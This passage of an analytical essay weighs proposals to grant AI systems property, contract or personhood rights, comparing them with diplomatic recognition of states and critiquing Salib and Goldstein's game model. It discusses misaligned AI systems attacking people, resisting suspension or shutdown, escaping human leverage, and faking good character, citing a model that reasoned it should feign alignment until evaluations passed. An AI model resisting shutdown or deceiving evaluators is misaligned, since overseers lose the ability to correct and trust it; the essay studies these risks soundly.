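Comparing 5,001 with 5,000 assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. This allows a discount of about 20% a year if there is one trade a day, but only 0.06% if there is one trade a year. The chance that trade will end for some other reason, such as a company replacing the system, has the same effect as a discount.

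The model also assumes that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. In the article's three-round example, each side has 8 after two rounds of trade and 12 after three, while a successful attack gives 10 in total. If the attacker could keep its earlier 8, attacking in the last round would give it 18 instead of the 12 from trade. Cooperation can survive this change if neither side knows which round will be the last, but only if future trade is valuable enough.

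Trade also has to remain worthwhile once AI systems are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, for the same reason that a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to prepare her tax return. If a system is short of specialised chips, it might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for more valuable work. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it might do better by taking theirs than by trading.

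Granting rights to AI systems could increase the danger if a system used its earnings to become powerful enough that it no longer feared or needed people. Salib and Goldstein think the benefits outweigh this risk because conflict is "practically assured" without rights. But that claim depends on the payoffs they chose for their model, and they acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. If most misaligned systems would never attack even without rights, giving them wealth would add danger and prevent few conflicts.

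The model also treats humanity as one player, a simplification it shares with models of unrecognised states. But the company that owned a system would lose the system's unpaid work, while most of the added safety would go to everyone else. Companies are therefore unlikely to grant these rights voluntarily, and would probably lobby against a law requiring them to.

### The case against personhood

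Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, argues that personhood would give companies a liability shield. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks that the firm would not take, and let it fail when something went wrong. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every AI person to hold assets or insurance and by also keeping its maker liable. Salib and Goldstein's three rights alone would not impose these requirements.

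Brakel also points out that companies can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight. If each copy could vote or had a right to free speech, the copies could overwhelm human voters and public debate. This is a strong objection to giving AI systems political rights, but a weaker one to giving them the right to own property and make contracts, which companies have without being able to vote. Even so, fining one copy might achieve little if another held the money.

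Brakel doubts that fines and the threat of shutdown would deter an AI system as they deter a person. Salib and Goldstein answer that a system that needs resources to pursue its goals would be worse off without them, whatever it feels. That is plausible for the systems in their model, but nobody has tested it on a system that owned anything.

Brakel quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that highly successful corporations with no humans behind them could lobby politicians and sue people. The public seems to share such doubts. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters in which 77% said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

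Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could grant AI personhood, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. One of several alternatives he lists is a limited status that would let an AI system act for people in areas such as trading or logistics, but never in its own name. The people behind it would stay liable, which would keep responsibility clear, but the system would not get the secure property that Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on.

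### Legal identity with an off-switch

Alexander and colleagues distinguish legal persons that the law creates and can abolish, such as companies, from those it recognises, such as human beings, who exist whether or not a state registers them. This resembles the distinction between the constitutive and declaratory theories of statehood, although that parallel is an inference.

Alexander and Simon (2026) note in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that states can dissolve the companies they create, so an AI system with corporate status would have an off-switch. A state may not, however, abolish a natural person. Critics including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, therefore worry that AI rights would make it harder to require an off-switch in dangerous systems.

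Alexander and Simon reply that switching a system off does not have to destroy it. If engineers save its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its current state, they can restart it later. The law already permits quarantine and detention before trial, and Alexander and Simon argue that American courts could allow suspension on similar grounds, with safeguards. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They do not think existing systems qualify as natural persons, and they do not advocate building any that would.

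Their proposal has a commitment problem of its own, because the system must believe that somebody will switch it back on. A long pause could also ruin a goal that has a deadline. In Salib and Goldstein's game, shutting a system down counts as an attack, so a system might resist suspension even if the law called it temporary. Time limits and independent judges would make the promise to restart it more believable.

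Deciding which systems qualify would be difficult too. Alexander and Simon's suggested criteria include acting on moral principles and keeping promises, so they, unlike Salib and Goldstein, would test for good character. A system seeking the status would then have a reason to fake good character. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of its model Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. The powers similarly accepted Romania's constitutional article of 1879, though it did not deliver what they had asked for.

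### States and AI systems compared

The table shows where each comparison comes from. "Inference" marks those that rest on the diplomatic cases and not on a source about AI.

| States and regimes | AI systems | Origin of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trade gives countries a reason to avoid war | Trade gives people and AI systems a reason to avoid conflict | Salib and Goldstein |
| Foreign companies and residents can enforce contracts without full political rights | AI systems could do the same | Salib and Goldstein |
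| A regime controls territory, taxes and an army | A system controls money, computing power or services | Inference |
| A patron makes up for non-recognition | Firms or states deal with the system anyway | Inference |
| Recognition brings a UN seat and access to state deposits | Standing brings secure property and access to courts | Inference |
| Governments ease sanctions in stages | Legislatures add rights one at a time | Inference; Chesterman proposes limited forms of status |
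| Governments derecognise a state | Courts suspend or dissolve an AI person | Inference; Alexander and Simon compare it with dissolving a company |

**Money is easier to seize than territory.** Outsiders could not take Kabul from the Taliban without a war, but the United States could freeze Afghan deposits in New York. An AI system's money would usually be in an account or on a server that some court could reach, so refusing it property rights should hurt it more than refusing recognition hurts a regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secure rights are worth 10 to a system, and that having a person hold its money is worth 2 because he might keep it. Secure rights would then be worth 8 more than the alternative, so the system would accept restrictions that reduced its gains by up to 8 in order to get them.

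**Firms could act as patrons.** If a foreign company offered the same system reliable accounts and servers worth 9, the system would accept only restrictions that made it worse off by less than 1. Such offers seem likely, because a capable system would have valuable services to sell. A government might also make such an offer. Brakel reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Chesterman expects that if one state gave AI systems legal personality, others would probably recognise it too. He mentions an international charter as one way to stop a single country from undermining the common position. The League's refusal to recognise Manchukuo suggests that such an agreement would weaken once a major power wanted something else more.

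**Courts matter more in daily business than a UN seat does.** The old Afghan mission has kept its seat but has little money and no vote. Property and contract rights would affect almost every deal an AI system made. Salib told Filan that reputation can support small deals between parties who know each other, but that complex economies need courts so that strangers can make commitments to each other. A system doing small jobs for regular customers might therefore lose little by having no legal standing, but one that wanted to lease a data centre could lose a great deal.

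**Legislatures could grant AI systems rights in stages.** They might start with a bank account that has a spending limit and add wider powers after inspections. That would be much easier than recognising a government in stages. But it conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's advice to grant rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a sign that people mean to cooperate. Once people have granted a right, they cannot offer it again as a reward. They can still threaten to remove it, which works better for a licence or a bank account than it has for recognition.

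**Courts could withdraw rights quickly.** If a system broke an agreement, a court could freeze its account the same day. As with recognition, though, the system would concede less for rights that are easy to take away. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to override AI rights after a serious attack. To keep the rights valuable in the meantime, the law would have to limit withdrawal to stated offences and let the system contest it.

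### Where the comparison breaks down

An unrecognised regime still governs its country, but AI systems run on chips and electricity that people own, and a company can switch off or retrain a system that refuses its terms. People hardly need to bargain while they have that power, and they have less to bargain with once a system can escape it. Offering standing gives people leverage mainly when they cannot simply impose their wishes but the system still depends on their courts and markets. Salib and Goldstein admit it will be hard to know when AI systems are about to reach moderate power. Their example of a system that people can turn off instantly is GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models.

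An AI system may also not remain the same party that made the bargain. The Soviet Union of 1935 was plainly the same state that had made promises in 1933. If a company retrains a system or runs a thousand copies of it, it is unclear which version or copy has to keep an earlier promise or owns the money. Salib and Goldstein leave this problem open, though they suggest that copies might count as one actor if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Alexander and Simon treat a lasting identity as a requirement for natural personhood and think it may be easier to establish for robots whose memory and computation are all in one body.

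An AI system may not value status. Governments want recognition partly for prestige, and the Taliban has kept asking for a UN seat that would not by itself bring in revenue. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It would value a contract for the computing power it brought, not the status. A system with no lasting goals would want neither computing power nor status, so refusing it rights would not work as a threat. A written request for rights would not show that a system wants them, because a system trained on human writing could produce one without having that goal.

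Finally, states recognise one another as formal equals, and no court above them could have made the Soviet Union pay its debts. A legislature that gave an AI system rights could also empower courts to enforce that system's duties. Bargains with AI systems would therefore be easier to enforce than diplomatic ones, provided that the courts remain stronger than the systems. Chesterman warns that the question may eventually become whether AI systems will recognise humans. By then people could no longer use legal standing as leverage. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain a system that had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them.
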